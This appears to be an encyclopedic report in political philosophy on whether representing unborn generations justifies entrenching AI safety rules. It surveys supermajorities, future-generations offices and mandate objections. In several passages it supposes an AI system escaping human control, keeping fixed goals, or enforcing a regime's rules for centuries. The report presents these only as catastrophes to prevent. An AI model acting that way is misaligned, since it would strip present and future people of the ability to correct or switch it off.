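# Representation of Future Generations as a Justification for Entrenched AI Safety Rules

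## What an entrenched AI safety rule is, and the argument from people who cannot vote

An entrenched rule is one that lawmakers cannot repeal as easily as an ordinary law. Constitutions commonly protect courts, elections and basic rights in this way. Rules on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), such as a ban on building systems above a certain level of capability without a licence, could have the same protection. One argument for entrenching them appeals to the interests of people who do not exist yet. An advanced AI system might kill everyone or help a single regime to rule permanently. Most of the people with a stake in preventing this will live in the future and cannot vote now. Philosophers and constitutional lawyers disagree about whether this entitles a present majority to bind the next one.

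### Degrees of entrenchment

*Entrenching and Undercutting* (Perry, 2015) summarises the legal scholar Nick Barber's account of entrenchment. In this account, every lawmaking body has default rules for changing the law, such as a quorum, a number of readings and a majority. An entrenching rule makes some change harder than the defaults would, and the law it protects is entrenched. The rule may require lawmakers to use a particular form of words, deliberate for a set period, or get wider agreement, either among themselves or from an outside body.

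An ordinary statute has no such protection. New Zealand's parliament passed the Water Services Entities Act in December 2022, and a new coalition government repealed it in February 2024.

Rules set by an independent regulator are a little better protected from change. Parliament can abolish a central bank by ordinary law, for example, so the bank is not entrenched in the strict sense, but ministers cannot overrule its interest rate decisions from month to month. Stix (2021) makes a related point about new AI agencies in *Foundations for the Future*: institutions are hard to change once they exist, so early choices about them will constrain later policy even if nobody meant to entrench anything.

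One AI example of a supermajority requirement comes from California. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media drafted rival ballot initiatives on chatbots and children for November 2026. According to Ballotpedia, the legislature could have amended the Common Sense version by a simple majority, while OpenAI's version required a two-thirds vote. They merged their proposals in January 2026. LAist reported that changing the merged measure would also require a two-thirds vote, and quoted a critic who complained that lawmakers could not "just come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appeared.

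A constitutional clause is usually harder to remove. In May 2026 the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, proposed one stating, in Newsday's wording, that "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". Two successive Greek parliaments must vote on any revision. In September the sitting parliament passed all the proposed revisions on to the next one, but none won 180 votes, or three-fifths of the 300 seats, according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). A proposal that wins 180 votes in the first parliament needs only a simple majority in the second, but one that falls short needs 180 votes there. The Greek clause also shows that an entrenched rule need not be strict, since it would be very hard to delete but forbids nothing in particular.

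A few constitutions go further and make some clauses unamendable. Germany's Basic Law bars any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity or the country's division into federal states, however large the majority in favor.

Treaties have no fixed place on this scale, because how hard one is to leave depends on its exit clause and on how other countries would react. The Paris Agreement on climate change bound the United States only weakly. *The Semi-Future Democracy* (Santos Campos, 2024) recounts how the country announced in 2017 that it would leave, gave formal notice in 2019 and came back in 2021 after an election. A treaty with a long notice period and real penalties would be harder to leave.

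### Harms that later people could not undo

Most harm from AI is correctable in the sense that a legislature can change the rules afterwards. If a crash between driverless cars kills someone, the death is final, but new rules for driverless cars can follow within a month. An irreversible AI catastrophe is a harm that later people could not undo, whatever they decided. The term covers human extinction, permanent loss of human control, and lock-in, which differ in ways that affect the argument.

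Extinction would leave nobody to amend any rule. It is also an awkward case for any theory based on representation, because there would be no future citizens for a safety rule to represent.

After a permanent loss of control, people still exist, but AI systems make the important decisions, and people cannot overrule those systems or switch them off.

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that later people are unable to change. *What is lock-in* collects some of the senses in which writers use the word. Stafforini and Vandermerwe count a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's much narrower definition requires a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, with values that never change, made possible by artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area).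 Under the broad definition, a democracy whose citizens freely renewed it for ten thousand years would, oddly, count as locked in, although they could have ended it at any election. Later people's inability to change things is what matters for an argument about what we owe them.

An AI system that escaped human control and kept its goals fixed would produce lock-in too, so the categories overlap. But lock-in can also happen with humans in charge. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite the economist Bryan Caplan's worry that AI-driven surveillance and life extension could let dictators keep power for a very long time. Tyrannies have so far tended to loosen when the tyrant died, but a ruler who did not die and could watch everyone would remove that opportunity for change.

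Milder damage can also be hard to reverse. In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out that a democracy depends on habits and informal norms as well as laws, and that once citizens lose confidence in their form of government, it may be impossible to restore. Thompson was not writing about AI, but his point suggests that "irreversible" has no sharp boundary and that people will disagree about which AI harms qualify.

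### The unborn, the young and the remote

In this report, "future generations" means people not yet born. Everyday political speech is less precise. For example, Mitsotakis defended the Greek clause by speaking of "the world that will host our children", which could mean toddlers or great-grandchildren. The merged California measure, which CalMatters (2026) described as an amendment to the state constitution, protects children who are using chatbots today.

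Children and the unborn both lack a vote, and Thompson counts both among the people whom democracies neglect. But a ten-year-old has parents who vote, can tell a researcher or a judge what she wants, and will be able to vote herself in a few years. Nobody can consult a person who will be born in 2150, so an argument that works for children may not apply to the unborn.

The unborn also divide into those who will share the world with people now alive and those who will not. The first group is large. *Futureproof Policymaking* (Walker and Ellis, 2024), a set of slides from the Welsh commissioner for future generations, shows births after 2023 reaching a total of 8 billion by 2083, about the size of the world's population in 2023. Many of those people will know someone who is at school today.

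Remote generations have no such links. Santos Campos calls theirs the "non-overlapping" future, when everyone alive will have been born after everyone alive today has died. Far more people could live then than live now. Barrett and Schmidt cite a conservative estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people, or about 10,000 for each person living today. Thompson accepts that citizens care about their children and grandchildren, but thinks this is no safeguard when a policy's largest effects come a century or more later. Political concepts may not apply over such long periods either. Santos Campos proposes to test them by applying them to the past, asking whether medieval landlords governed us, or whether a dictator who spoke of his nation's future represented the people now living in it. Students who agree that we have duties to future people tend to disagree about such questions.

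### The argument in five steps

In *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy explains that supporters of institutions for future people usually defend them on two grounds. The first is that such institutions protect future people's rights and share burdens more fairly between generations. The second is legitimacy, since a decision that ignores people whose basic interests it will affect is flawed as a decision, even if it turns out well. The argument for entrenched AI rules draws mainly on the second ground. The version below is a reconstruction, since no single author has put it in quite these terms.

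1. People whose interests a decision affects have a claim to be counted in it. (Philosophers call this the all-affected principle.)
2. Decisions about AI affect future people, and future people cannot vote.
3. Elected majorities give the interests of future people too little weight.
4. Some of the harms that AI could do are ones that no later majority could correct.
5. So a legislature or a people may place rules against those harms beyond easy repeal.

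The third premise is Thompson's "presentism", the tendency of democratic politics to favour people alive now over people who will live later. He traces it to several causes. People prefer the immediate to the distant, and responsive governments act on that preference. A long tradition in democratic theory treats each person as the best guardian of their own interests, which leaves out anyone who is not there to guard them. Politicians hold office for short terms and want results within them. Older voters are numerous, and public spending tends to favour them.

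None of this implies that dictatorships do better. On an index of intergenerational solidarity that Santos Campos cites, democracies average 60 points and autocracies 42. The premise is that democracies give future people less than they are due, which can be true even if democracies do better than every autocracy.

The case for entrenchment would be weak without the fourth premise. If a legislature neglects the future, later voters can elect a different one to repair the damage, at a cost, unless the damage is a catastrophe that nobody can undo. The premise also means that the argument doesn't support entrenching rules on matters such as copyright or chatbots in schools, where a later majority can change course.

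The conclusion does not strictly follow, even if all the premises are true. The argument also assumes that present lawmakers can write a rule that will still be sound when the technology has changed, which the Californian critic doubted. It further assumes that making repeal difficult is a good cure for the neglect of future people. Barber's account of entrenchment, as Perry summarises it, raises a problem for this second assumption because it holds that different hurdles suit different dangers. A compulsory delay is a sensible guard against moral panic, while requiring a region's consent can protect it from being pushed around by a national legislature.

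Future people look most like the region, since others are deciding their affairs, but they cannot consent. A two-thirds requirement doesn't solve this, because it only adds the agreement of more present voters, who, according to the third premise, neglect future people. The alternative is to ask a proxy representative, a person or body charged with speaking for people who cannot choose, instruct or remove it. A defender of the supermajority can answer that the rule doesn't need to give future people a voice, only to stop a narrow majority from hastily removing a protection. That is reasonable, though it makes the rule seem more like a safeguard against hasty change than a form of representation.

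### From climate and debt to AI

This way of thinking developed around climate change, public debt and nuclear waste, which will stay dangerous for longer than any state has lasted. Thompson's examples include global warming, genetic engineering and pensions paid from current taxes. Santos Campos begins with debt, youth unemployment, pensions and the climate. AI is somewhat different. Carbon dioxide and debt build up over decades and nobody doubts that they exist, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a single event or a fairly quick transition, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

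Barrett and Schmidt come closest to connecting the two. They discuss extinction and the lock-in of an AI system's values, and ask whether legitimacy and democracy require governments to include future people. But they list AI governance among the subjects that political philosophers still need to work on. Other applications are more limited. Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, connect AI governance to the Declaration on Future Generations, which United Nations member states adopted in September 2024. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) is about fair access to AI and the energy it consumes, and does not address catastrophe.

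Politicians have made the connection more readily. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a British politician called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, both as something owed to present citizens and as a safeguard for future generations. Companies would have to obey these rules, but a later parliament could still repeal them. Mitsotakis proposed entrenchment and appealed to the future, but he did not explain why people without a vote should have a constitutional clause in their favour. Applying the philosophers' premises to an entrenched AI rule therefore extends their work to a case that most of them did not have in mind.

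Four positions on that extension differ over which steps they accept. People who see entrenched rules as representation of the unborn accept all five, and regard the rule as the way future people get counted. People who object that nobody has a mandate from the unborn can accept the second, third and fourth premises, but they deny that the claim in the first can give anyone authority to act in future people's name, so they reject the fifth step as an act of representation. Setälä (2024) is among them, and in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* expects such representation to remain inadequate because it lacks accountability. People who worry about past generations controlling later ones can grant the four premises and still reject the conclusion, because an entrenched rule binds the later citizens it is supposed to protect. People who think the interests of the living are enough accept the fourth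 premise, and often the conclusion, but consider the first three unnecessary, since a catastrophe that ended the human future would also kill or subjugate everyone alive at the time.

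## The case for treating such rules as representation of the unborn

People who hold this position start from the all-affected principle, the principle that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Fung and Gray trace the principle to the Roman law maxim that all must approve what touches all alike. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, though he admitted that it seemed to give Latin Americans a claim to vote in United States elections. The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a decision legally binds, but Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle.

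Fung and Gray open with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This brings milder weather to some people around the world and worse storms to others, and hardly any of them can vote in Texas. A company that trains an AI system it may not be able to control puts foreigners and people not yet born in much the same position.

### From counting interests to speaking for them

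Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, applies the principle directly to the unborn, because people born after any law passes will live with its results. He considers Geoffrey Brennan's objection that for about three centuries each generation has done better than the one before. Applied to AI, the objection is that advanced AI will make later people so much richer and healthier that delay is a greater risk to them than haste. Rose replies to Brennan that a dictator who looks after his subjects well still gives them no say, and that prosperity doesn't cancel a claim to be counted. He adds that the good record was partly luck, since the Cold War could have gone much worse. For AI, the point about luck is the more important one, because a single irreversible catastrophe would end the upward trend.

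People can have a claim to be counted without having a representative. Fung and Gray describe several kinds of influence, such as voting, speaking at a council meeting or joining a protest. They also include a weaker kind, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. Future people can have only this weaker kind, and a conscientious parliament could in principle provide it without help.

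Supporters of representation doubt that parliaments will look after future generations. Rose quotes Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, who observed in 1983 that representatives naturally attend to the people who can vote them out. *Institutions for the Long Run* cites research that found that US states which gave women the vote before the rest of the country promptly raised public spending and passed more progressive divorce laws. Male voters and politicians could have done this earlier out of concern for women, but mostly had not. Goodwill towards people without a vote therefore seems to be a poor substitute for political power.

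The comparison is limited because women used the vote to speak for themselves. Thompson points out that widening the franchise does nothing for people who cannot yet be citizens. Rose concludes that future people can enter today's politics only through proxies or special procedures. An entrenched safety rule is a special procedure. Supporters can call it representation in the sense that it stops a bare majority where a spokesman for the unborn would have objected, although it provides no such spokesman.

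A spokesman would also have to know what to object to. International IDEA's *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026), which is mainly about climate change and the environment, blames governments' failure to plan ahead on electoral cycles and political incentives, but also on the difficulty of working out precisely what future generations' interests are. Thompson's theory is meant to get round this difficulty.

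### Thompson's democratic trusteeship

Thompson sees some value in presentism, since a government that listens to living citizens is less likely to sacrifice them for some distant utopia. But he objects that the same responsiveness leaves out people who come later. The causes he names, such as impatience, short terms of office and the weight of older voters, would operate even if every politician were public-spirited. A well-meaning minister with four years in office, for example, will look for good she can do in that time.

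He distinguishes presentism from ordinary short-sightedness. A 30-year-old voter who ignores a danger expected in 2050 is being imprudent about her own life, and others can appeal to her self-interest to change her mind. That appeal fails if the danger is expected in 2150, because the people making the sacrifice would not benefit from it.

Thompson rejects the idea of giving future people a representative to ask for what they will want, because we know too little about what that will be. Nobody can be confident that people several centuries from now will want national parks, or will even need renewable fuels. He accepts that this ignorance rules out representing the whole range of their needs and wishes.

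Thompson does not think that existing theories of justice can fill the gap either. The best known is John Rawls's, which asks what principles people would choose for their society from an "original position", in which they did not know who they would turn out to be or which generation they belonged to. In Rawls's first version, the choosers were self-interested and had little reason to save for remote descendants, since nothing they chose could change what their ancestors had already done. Rawls later required them to choose a principle of saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Thompson thinks this change already turns the choosers into something like trustees. Theories that add up welfare give citizens little motive to act, and some of them recommend an ever larger population at an ever lower standard of living. Present policies also affect who will be born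 (the non-identity problem), which makes it hard to speak for particular future individuals.

Thompson argues that because we do not know what later citizens will want, we should leave them a way of deciding for themselves. Present citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process, not of everything that might be good for their successors. He offers two versions of this duty. In the milder one, each generation should leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decision as it has itself. This borrows from John Locke, who allowed people to take land as long as they left "enough and as good" for others. In the more demanding version, each generation should increase the next one's capacity as far as it can without reducing its own.

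Either way, the capacity must be competent. Thompson opposes maximising the power of whatever majority happens to exist, because this would forbid even constraints that later majorities would welcome. He allows constraints that a majority needs to reach a settled and informed judgment. Otherwise, later citizens should be free to make changes such as adopting a different electoral system or using referendums more.

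He suggests giving this duty to an office modelled on the tribunes of the plebs, who defended a class otherwise unrepresented in the politics of the Roman Republic. The modern trustees could be an expert commission or an assembly of ordinary citizens. They could temporarily stop a government action that seriously threatened later citizens' ability to govern themselves, but an independent court would have to review the challenge. They could also make the government publish a justification for any damage to that ability.

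Thompson would not welcome every entrenched rule. He warns that constitutional prohibitions can prevent later representatives from responding to technological change, and he wants his trustees to be able to recommend a constitutional convention when this happens. On his theory, an AI safety rule would have to protect self-government, and being good policy would not be enough.

### Why lock-in suits the argument

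Rules against lock-in and loss of control have a good claim to qualify. Thompson does not apply his argument to AI, but doing so is a small step. After lock-in or loss of control, elections might continue but would decide nothing important, and later citizens would have far less than "enough and as good". A rule that forbids developers from risking either outcome removes one option from later electorates but protects their power over everything else, so supporters can argue that it protects more votes than it overrides.

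Barrett and Schmidt reach a similar view from uncertainty about ethics. They argue that because we might be wrong about which values are correct, we should be careful not to lock any of them in for a very long time, and that free societies are less likely to do so. They also describe an argument from republican political philosophy, which holds that a person dominates you if he has unchecked power to interfere in your life, even if he never uses it. Some republicans believe that earlier generations have this kind of power over later ones. An entrenched safety rule would let the present generation give up a little of that power.

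The claim about votes depends on how many decisions a safety rule takes from electorates and how many it preserves for them. For a rough calculation, suppose a country has *N* elections ahead of it, and a safety rule removes a fraction *s* of what each electorate could otherwise decide for the next *T* elections. Suppose the rule also lowers the chance of an early lock-in by *p*, and lock-in would leave later electorates nothing to decide. The rule then removes *sT* elections' worth of decisions and preserves about *pN* on average.

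If the rule is permanent, *T* equals *N*, so the length of the future doesn't affect the comparison and the rule is worth having only if *p* is greater than *s*. With *s* at one in a thousand, a permanent rule must cut the chance of lock-in by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the rule lasts for only ten elections out of a thousand, it must cut that chance by more than 0.001 percentage points. The large number of future voters is therefore a strong reason for a rule that covers a dangerous period and then comes up for renewal, but it adds nothing to the case for a permanent one. This assumes that the danger passes within those ten elections, which nobody knows, and there are no reliable figures for *p*.

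### Seats, delays and a second chamber

Thompson's trustees could temporarily obstruct a government but not outvote it. Some writers would give future generations a share of legislative power. In *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, Ekeli compares a model that reserves seats in parliament with one that strengthens ordinary minorities.

Rose notes that Kavka and Warren proposed reserved seats as early as 1983. Andrew Dobson later suggested that members of environmental groups should elect the special representatives, which would have given those members two votes and everyone else one. Ekeli's version, as Rose describes it, sets aside 5% of the seats for representatives elected by all citizens or appointed by the president. A qualified majority of these representatives could postpone a harmful bill for up to two years. In a parliament of 300, they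 would hold 15 seats, and with a two-thirds threshold, ten of them could delay a law that the other 290 members wanted. Thompson objects that any such quota is arbitrary, because seats obviously can't be allocated in proportion to the number of future people. The state would also have to decide which parties were genuinely devoted to the future before letting them stand.

Sub-majority rules avoid both difficulties. They create no special seats, and every citizen keeps one equal vote. If a large enough minority of ordinary members expects a bill to harm future people, it can suspend the bill until the next election or call a referendum on it. Ekeli aims to make parliaments deliberate more about the future and to draw the public into the argument.

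This power would protect existing AI rules well, since a government that wanted to scrap a licensing law would have to fight an election over it. But a minority that can only delay bills cannot pass one, so the power would not help when the danger comes from having no law. Members who favour rapid development could even use it to delay a new safety rule, on the ground that future people need the technology.

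Simon Caney proposes a gentler package of reforms. According to Rose's summary, the government would publish a manifesto setting out long-term trends and options, and parliament would debate it on an annual "Visions for the Future" day. A parliamentary committee and an independent council of scholars would assess policies, and performance indicators would show whether the government was meeting its long-term targets. Politicians would have to discuss AI catastrophe in public and explain what they were doing about it, but they could still repeal any rule.

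John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, combine modest proposals with a very ambitious one. Both are longtermists, who regard improving the far future as a matter of great moral importance. They think that governments could adopt three of their reforms now:

- Research institutes inside government would report on long-term trends and on the likely effects of policy.
- "Futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 citizens, drawn by lot for terms of about two years, would advise the government on behalf of future generations.
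- Posterity impact statements would oblige legislators to set out the long-term effects of a bill. In a stricter version, they would have to pay an insurance premium against the expected damage.

None of these bodies could veto a law, and a legislature could abolish them. The United States had a research institute of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. It produced 750 studies, and 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey rated its reports as useful or better, but Congress still closed it. John and MacAskill still prefer to begin with mild reforms, because they think a new government is less likely to repeal them than stronger ones.

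For the coming decades and centuries, John and MacAskill suggest an upper house devoted to future generations, though they call the scheme speculative. Its members would be citizens drawn by lot, some of them experts, and no bill could become law without its consent. A government that wanted to repeal an AI safety rule would then have to persuade a body whose only task was to protect future people. This comes closer to giving future people a veto than a two-thirds requirement does. Because the members would still be people living now, the house would have to justify its decisions by measurable long-term targets, and its members' pensions would depend on results several decades later.

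In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, Tyler John works out the pension idea in detail for a futures assembly. The assembly sitting some 30 years later would judge how well its predecessor had served future people and set the pension bonuses accordingly. A still later assembly would judge that one in turn, so each would have a reason to anticipate what its successors will value, and its planning could extend far beyond any member's lifetime. The economist Charlotte Siegmann proved that the incentive can hold, provided that nobody knows which assembly will be the last and that the chance of collapse in each generation is low enough. John concedes that the same incentives could sustain a corrupt line of assemblies that kept rewarding one another. The scheme fits AI lock-in poorly, because a regime with permanent power would choose the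 judges and might well reward the people who had let it take power.

John and MacAskill treat entrenchment mostly as a missing tool, observing that governments lack strong ways to commit themselves. Voters and firms expect the next government to break its predecessor's promises, so they resist paying now for benefits that may never arrive. A company that abandons a profitable but dangerous AI system similarly worries that its rivals will not face the same rule in five years. John and MacAskill list new commitment mechanisms among the ideas that need more research. On this reasoning, an entrenched rule serves future people by making a promise to them credible, whether or not anyone represents them.

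### From representing the future to doubting democracy

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, draw a much more radical conclusion from similar premises. They start from Rawls's original position, where the choosers must pick principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Nobody would want their ancestors to have followed principles that let humanity die out or fall under a tyranny from which it could never recover. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk of such a catastrophe in the next century is about one in six. They argue that the choosers would care a great deal about reducing this risk even if it were several times lower.

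The choosers don't know their own place in society, but they know general facts about politics. Porter and Gibbons think three of these facts count against democracy. Voters know little about politics, because learning takes effort and one vote changes almost nothing. For the same reason, they have little incentive to give up comfortable false beliefs. And elected politicians favour the short term. The choosers should therefore doubt whether democracy is always the best system for reducing existential risk. They also know that people have tried only a small fraction of the possible alternatives. So they have a reason to let societies experiment instead of making democracy a requirement of justice.

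Porter and Gibbons would limit the experiments. They drop Rawls's demand for equal political liberty, which includes an equal right to vote and to seek office, but keep his other principles, such as freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. Those principles rule out today's autocracies but could allow a system that gave more power to well-informed citizens or chose its rulers by lot. Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know that any of these systems would do better, and they describe their argument as a significant reason against requiring democracy that other reasons might outweigh.

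AI plays a smaller part in the argument than one might expect. Porter and Gibbons give AI with the wrong values as an example of a danger too technical for most voters to understand. But they also say its seriousness is still disputed, and the choosers may rely only on uncontroversial facts. The risks they treat as uncontroversial include asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Porter and Gibbons go well beyond representation, because they would permit a society to give some living citizens less of a say, whereas a representative for the unborn adds a voice to a decision in which the living still take part as equals. An entrenched AI rule departs much less from majority rule, since everyone keeps an equal vote and only one law becomes harder to change. Porter and Gibbons accept that supermajority requirements and similar devices might help, but point out that democracies already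 have many different constraints on majorities and that most do next to nothing about existential risk. They also warn that constitutional clauses and ombudsmen for the future might only replace ignorant short-termism with ignorant longtermism. Supporters of entrenched AI rules should take that warning seriously, since a rule written by people who misunderstand the technology would be both mistaken and hard to correct.

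The argument is less convincing as a reason to give up on democracy. Porter and Gibbons do have some support, since Barrett and Schmidt report John Halstead's finding that nearly all major theories of democracy allow good results to outweigh fair procedure when the stakes are very high. But the doubt about whether democracy *always* minimises the risk applies to any other system too. An experiment with government is also only safe if people can end it when it goes badly, which is harder for citizens who have lost their equal vote. A failed experiment could itself become a lock-in. Barrett and Schmidt conclude that the danger of permanent tyranny is more likely to strengthen the case for democracy than to weaken it. Thompson's followers have a further reason not to go as far as Porter and Gibbons, because what a trustee holds for later citizens is their power to govern themselves.

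### Interests that nearly all future people share

Even on its own terms, the case for representation supports only a few kinds of rule. Thompson's doubts about guessing future preferences apply more strongly to matters of taste than to basic harms. He quotes the philosopher Brian Barry's remark that our remote descendants are unlikely to want skin cancer or soil erosion, whatever else they may like. Rose would keep constitutional commitments as few and as general as possible. His "reflective paternalism" holds that, since we will shape later people's lives whatever we do, we should do so deliberately and with their freedom to decide in mind. He admits that even this imposes a value on them, since some may be quite happy with less choice.

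Nearly all future people, whatever their religion or politics, will have an interest in staying alive and in being able to overrule or switch off the machines that govern their lives. A rule requiring developers to prove that they can shut down a powerful system before they release it would serve both interests. There may be good reasons today to reserve certain jobs for humans or to bar AI from deciding court cases, but people in 2150 might prefer that AI do this work, so a legislator who supports such a rule cannot claim to speak for them.

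A permanent ban on any AI more capable than people is harder to justify as representation of future generations. It would protect them from catastrophe but could also deny them medicines and other discoveries they would badly want, so their shared interests better support a ban that lasts only until such systems are safe. Future people may also not all be human. Barrett and Schmidt note that estimates of the future population rise as high as 10<sup>45</sup> if we allow some chance that people will settle the stars or that future minds will be digital. If digital minds come to exist and have interests of their own, a clause that kept biological humans in charge for ever would favour some future people over others, so it would be hard to claim that the clause represented them all.

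## The objection that appointed representatives have no mandate

Knowing what people want does not give anyone the right to act for them. A neighbour who knows you want your roof mended still cannot sign the contract in your name. Critics of proxy representation think a commissioner for future generations likewise has no right to act for them, even if her views on AI are sound.

Suppose a country requires a licence for training very powerful AI systems, and a commissioner for future generations can veto changes to this law. Parliament votes by 160 to 140 to repeal it, and the commissioner blocks the repeal on behalf of people who will be born after 2100. Those people did not authorise her. They cannot dismiss her if she represents them badly, or contradict her if she is wrong about what they want. An answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

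### Authorisation

Most discussions of mandates start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which describes two formal views of what makes someone a representative. On the authorisation view, which Pitkin traced to Thomas Hobbes, a representative is someone to whom others have given the right to act for them. On the accountability view, she is someone who will have to answer to them afterwards. Elections provide both authorisation and accountability. Pitkin thought both views incomplete because neither explains what a representative should do between elections. On her own view, a representative acts in the interest of the people she represents and responds to them. Those people must be capable of judging for themselves, or she is merely taking care of them. A commissioner for the unborn fails both formal tests, and probably Pitkin's own, since there is nobody to respond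 to.

The law lets some people act for others who never chose them. Parents decide for small children, and courts appoint guardians for adults with severe dementia. A relative who consents to surgery for an unconscious patient has to ask what the patient would have agreed to. In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams draw on this practice and think that someone could legitimately represent future people on similar terms.

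The analogy is weaker than it looks because future people have no past wishes to consult, and the commissioner will die before most of them can complain. The patient's family, by contrast, may know her religion and what she said about hospitals, and the child will grow up and may then take a dishonest guardian to court.

The two also differ in what they can decide. A guardian manages her ward's affairs. She can refuse an operation for him, but she can't stop his neighbours from having one. The commissioner restricts what living citizens may do, and they are competent adults with votes. A closer parallel is the person a court appoints to speak for a child in a custody dispute. She can call evidence and argue the child's case, but the judge decides. This parallel supports giving future people an advocate in parliament, but not giving that advocate a veto.

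A legislature can give appointed representatives some of the authority they lack. Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, calls this "derivative legitimacy", a term from the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon. Legislatures create independent agencies when they recognise a risk that the political system will work badly, and the agencies derive their authority from the law that set them up. An office for future generations is meant to correct one such failing, short-termism. Smith argues that such an office differs from rule by unelected guardians because the legislature can take away the powers it has granted.

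This is a good defence of an ordinary office, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to entrench one. If the office is legitimate because parliament can revoke it, making it harder to revoke makes it less legitimate. Smith acknowledges that a higher threshold for removal worries some democratic theorists. The office's authority also doesn't come from the people it is meant to represent. Parliament can tell an official to think about the people of 2150, but it can't pass on a mandate from them because it doesn't have one.

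Some theorists deny that representation needs elections. Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2006 that someone becomes a representative when the relevant audience recognises her as one, under whatever rules that audience uses. For example, the United Nations accepts a dictator's ambassador as his country's representative, although his compatriots had no part in choosing him. By this standard, our commissioner represents future people as soon as parliament and the courts treat her as doing so. But Rehfeld distinguished being a representative from being a legitimate one, so his theory would make the commissioner a representative without answering the objection that she has no mandate.

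Michael Saward's theory is more demanding. He treats representation as a claim to speak for a group, which the group can accept or reject. A trade unionist or a campaigner can make such a claim without standing for election. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, Beckman (2025) also doubts that authorisation is always necessary, and argues that some unauthorised claims can be democratically legitimate.

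The unborn can't accept or reject a claim either, so Byskov and Hyams propose a test of hypothetical acceptance. A representative is legitimate if we can reasonably expect that future people would, if they could, approve of how she represents them. Any politician could claim to pass this test, so Byskov and Hyams add two requirements. She must have experienced the kind of harm that future people will face, because she can't learn from scientific data what it is like to live with it. She must also be motivated to help them. Because professed concern is easy to fake, they rely on experience here too, citing psychological evidence that people who have suffered something tend to feel empathy for others who suffer it, and that empathy leads them to help. They conclude that people whom climate change is already harming should represent future generations on climate policy.

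Byskov and Hyams do not discuss AI, and their test is hard to apply to it. A farmer who has lost crops to drought has experienced a milder version of what later farmers will face, but nobody has experienced human extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines. For lock-in, the best candidates may be people who grew up under a dictatorship, although that experience would not help them judge whether a particular AI system is dangerous. Children are another popular choice because they will live longest with the results, but Setälä notes that they may not care more about the future than adults do.

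In criticizing Rawls, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a deeper problem for hypothetical agreement, which Byskov and Hyams discuss without taking sides. He argued that if an arrangement is fair to someone, its fairness is the reason to adopt it, and saying that she would have agreed adds nothing. If he is right, the commissioner has no mandate, only an argument that her decision is fair to future people. Any member of parliament could make the same argument, and nobody would think it entitled him to overrule the other 299.

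### Whether future people are owed a say

Beckman denies that future people are entitled to a say, whereas the objection so far has been that they are entitled to one but have no way to exercise it. He relies on a version of the all-subjected principle in which people's entitlement to a say depends on whether the government actually governs them. According to Beckman, imposing a burden on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. A country that pollutes a river burdens people downstream in the next country but does not govern them. A law can also govern people without burdening them, such as a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

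Beckman bases democratic claims on de facto authority, roughly the power to issue rules that people generally follow. He thinks present governments are unlikely ever to have such authority over future people, because later legislators, judges and police will decide which of our laws to keep and enforce. If so, present governments may harm future people but do not rule them, and future people have no democratic claim that a representative could exercise for them.

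*A Fiduciary Conception of Democracy* contains a reply, though it is about pollution and natural resources. It points out that future citizens will join the electorate only after others have made critical decisions that nobody can undo. People alive now therefore rule future people as well as themselves, without future people's consent. Beckman could answer that this confuses ruling people with harming them. If we let a city sink into the sea, its inhabitants' grandchildren lose something irreplaceable, but they do not live under our laws.

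Beckman's answer works for some AI catastrophes and fails for others. Extinction is the greatest harm on the list, but unlike lock-in, it leaves nobody to govern. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025), in *Intergenerational Subjection*, argue that the dead can rule later generations through intermediaries. This happens when earlier people try to guide later behaviour by law, and later officials accept the inherited law as a reason for action and have the power to enforce it. They also discuss the philosopher Axel Gosseries, who allowed that a generation could enforce its rules after its death by leaving behind "intelligent time bombs" that responded to later events, but dismissed this as far-fetched.

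An AI system that enforced a regime's rules for centuries would be close to Gosseries's time bomb, although none of these philosophers was writing about AI. Beckman doubts that we rule the future, because human officials can refuse to carry out an old law. A machine built to preserve the regime would keep enforcing its laws. People born under the regime would then be fully subject to its founders' rules, and even the all-subjected principle would support their claim to a say in whether anyone builds the machine.

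Either principle can therefore support a rule against lock-in, while a rule against extinction needs support from the all-affected principle or an ordinary moral duty not to destroy the future. Beckman does not dispute that duty, since he denies only that democracy requires including future people. Setälä makes a similar distinction when she calls the all-affected principle a principle of justice, whereas democracy is about self-government.

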